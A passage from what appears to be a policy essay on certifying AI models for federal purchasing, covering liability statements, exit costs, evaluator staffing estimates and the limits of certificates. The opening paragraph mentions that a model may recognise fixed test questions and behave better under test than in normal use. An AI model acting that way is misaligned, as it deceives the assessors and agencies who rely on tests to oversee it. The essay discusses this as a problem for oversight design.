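A fixed set of test questions can also leak, or a model may recognize it and behave better than it does in normal use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in tests than on the road. Assessors could replace some of the questions each month and check a random sample of the government's real conversations with the model. They would first have to remove names and medical details from those conversations, which takes time and sometimes removes what made a case hard.

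Legal liability could help address some of the problems that tests miss. A senior officer of the developer would sign a statement naming the model version, its standing instructions and every relevant safety test the company had run, including those the model failed. If the officer knowingly lied, the statement could lead to a False Claims Act case, and employees would have a reason to expose the lie. Developers that test more would have more failures to list, so the scheme would also need to require a minimum set of tests from every developer.

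A certificate shouldn't protect a developer from other lawsuits, as it could have under SB 813. That protection makes a certificate more valuable, which gives developers more reason to choose a lenient verifier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) otherwise criticizes Amodei's plan but agrees with him that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from liability.

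### Keeping refusal affordable

FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies already relied on it. A scheme for AI models could prevent such reliance by limiting use before review. An agency could be allowed to try an uncertified model for up to a year, with at most 50 employees and only data that it could release to the public. Permission would then end automatically, even if the developer had delayed the review. The same limits would apply to products offered free or for 42 cents.

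Some delays would do harm. If a new tool could halve the time claimants wait for a decision, most would still wait the full time while the agency tried the tool with 50 employees. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at scale. The rule would favor certified models over newer ones that may be better.

Agencies would also need a way to stop using products they had already adopted. In the earlier hypothetical example, a serious flaw would cost an agency $50 million and leaving the product would cost $10 million, so dropping the product makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is above 20%. To prepare, the agency could keep its files in a format that other products can read, test a second supplier every year and set money aside for the move. If that cut the cost of leaving to $3 million, the threshold would fall to 6%. The agency would then drop a model with a 10% chance of a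 serious flaw, which it would otherwise have kept.

Whether the plan is worth $500,000 a year depends on how often the agency needs it. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the agency can either accept an expected loss of $5 million or leave for $3 million, so having the plan saves it $2 million. The plan pays for itself if such a decision comes up at least once every four years. This calculation leaves out the effect on vendors, who would gain less by dragging out a review. GSA's clause makes the contractor pay some of the cost of leaving, but only up to a quarter of the order's value, so most of the money would probably have to come from the agency's budget.

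### How many evaluators the scheme would need

Suppose that ten developers sell models to the government. Each releases five new models a year and makes 20 smaller changes.

| Work in one year | Number | Evaluator-weeks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests of new models | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Quick tests of smaller changes | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Full tests after false alarms (5% of changes) | 10 | 30 | 300 |
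| Reviews of whole companies | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Government re-checks (20% of new models) | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Tests of small firms' products | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| All work | | | 2,850 |

If each evaluator worked 40 weeks a year, this would take about 71 evaluators, or 89 with 25% spare capacity. At $400,000 a year per evaluator, including salary, equipment and overhead, the total would be about $36 million a year. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop. But CAISI would have other work to do, and Congress often provides less than it authorizes.

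The result depends mostly on the assumed number of new models and the assumed time per test. Re-checks take half as long as full tests in every row.

| Pace | New models per developer | Weeks per full test | Evaluators, with spare capacity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 15 | 48 | $19 million |
| Middle | 5 | 30 | 89 | $36 million |
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 253 | $101 million |

METR's six people at Anthropic could supply 240 evaluator-weeks a year. That would be about enough for one developer in the middle case, which requires 255 evaluator-weeks, not counting small firms' products. In the fast case, the developer would need 780 evaluator-weeks, or almost 20 people.

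A scheme that opened too early would quickly fall behind. In the middle case, with 40 evaluators, it would be 1,250 evaluator-weeks short by the end of the first year. If the whole shortfall were in testing new models, about 42 of the 50 would still be waiting to be tested.

Even a fully staffed scheme would cause delay. A full test would take six people five weeks, while each developer would replace its model about every ten weeks. Federal employees would therefore be one model behind about half the time, unless developers let assessors start before the public release. Amodei's plan could reduce this delay because it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, which would leave time for a five-week test.

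AI systems could do some of the testing and reduce the staff needed. But if most assessors used a tool from one of the companies they assess, they would again depend on a client.

### There is no agreed list of requirements

CMMC assessors check 110 written requirements. Nothing similar exists for the behavior of AI models, which makes them hard to certify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's third-party audits and purchasing requirement rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The government has kept its own framework for reviewing advanced models private, and officials would not comment on whether they planned to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

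A scheme could start with what assessors can already check. They can confirm that the government is getting the certified version of a model, that the developer ran the tests it promised, and that customers' files are not used for training. They can also count the errors in a model's summaries of an agency's old case files, and the agency can decide in advance how many it will accept. Waiting for a complete list of requirements would leave all of this unchecked, and FedRAMP and CMMC both revised their requirements over time.

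If assessors checked only a developer's own promises, though, the company that promised least would find it easiest to pass. For a similar reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding standards (ARI, 2026). A government minimum would help with security and accuracy, but there is no adequate solution yet for the most serious dangers. Experts have not agreed how much help with a weapon is too much, and they have no reliable way to show that a model that behaves well in tests will do so elsewhere. An assessor can report what it found, but should not certify a model as safe in these respects.

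### A few sellers are hard to refuse

If most agencies rely on two or three developers, a threat to stop buying from one of them may not be credible. The government tried to exclude Anthropic in 2026, which shows that it can refuse a leading developer. But that dispute was about terms of use, and civilian agencies could get Claude at a 40% discount by October.

Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. An agency could reject one version of a model and keep the previous one, or bar a model from benefit decisions while still using it to draft letters. It could also stop new agencies from signing up, or pay less until the developer fixed the problem. A purchaser doesn't need proof of a catastrophe to do any of this. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing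 or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

These measures work if another model is better. If all the leading models share a flaw, an agency with an exit plan has no better model to switch to, so it must either accept the flaw or go back to doing the work without AI. Some agencies will no longer have the staff to do that.

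### Purchasing reaches only companies that sell to the government

A developer that doesn't want federal customers can ignore a scheme that applies only to federal purchasing. The certificate could still spread if banks, hospitals and insurers asked for it, and a developer that had paid for a test would have a reason to advertise the result. Training a separate model for the government would also be expensive, so improvements made to win federal sales would often reach other customers too.

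This is less certain because FedRAMP's requirements led companies to build separate government versions of their products. An AI developer could do the same more cheaply by adding safeguards around its usual model and offering them only to agencies. The scheme also would not cover a model that a company used only in-house, perhaps to help build the next one, because nobody buys it.

Only a law that applies whether or not a company sells to the government would adequately address that gap. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that states have also acted, with Illinois passing a frontier model safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared. That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three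 Years* (2026), but none of the three current federal bills would override stronger state laws.

### A certificate may reassure people falsely

An agency that sees a certificate may test less carefully itself. Suppose the benefits agency's own tests would find 60% of serious flaws, an assessor's would find 50%, and the flaws each finds are independent of those the other finds. If the agency kept testing as before, only 20% of serious flaws would get past both. But if it relied on the certificate and cut back until its tests found just 10%, 45% would get through, compared with 40% without a certificate.

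A narrow certificate would reduce this danger. It would list the model version, covered uses, assurance level, expiry date and anything the assessor had not tested. Agencies would still have to test the model on their own files. FedRAMP presumes that an existing assessment is adequate, which is reasonable for encryption because it works the same for every customer, but would be a mistake for summaries of medical files because a result from one agency may not hold at another.

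This is a fair answer for purchasing officials, who can be required to read the certificate and run a test. It helps the public much less, because a claimant who hears that the government has certified the AI handling their case is unlikely to see the list of what nobody tested.
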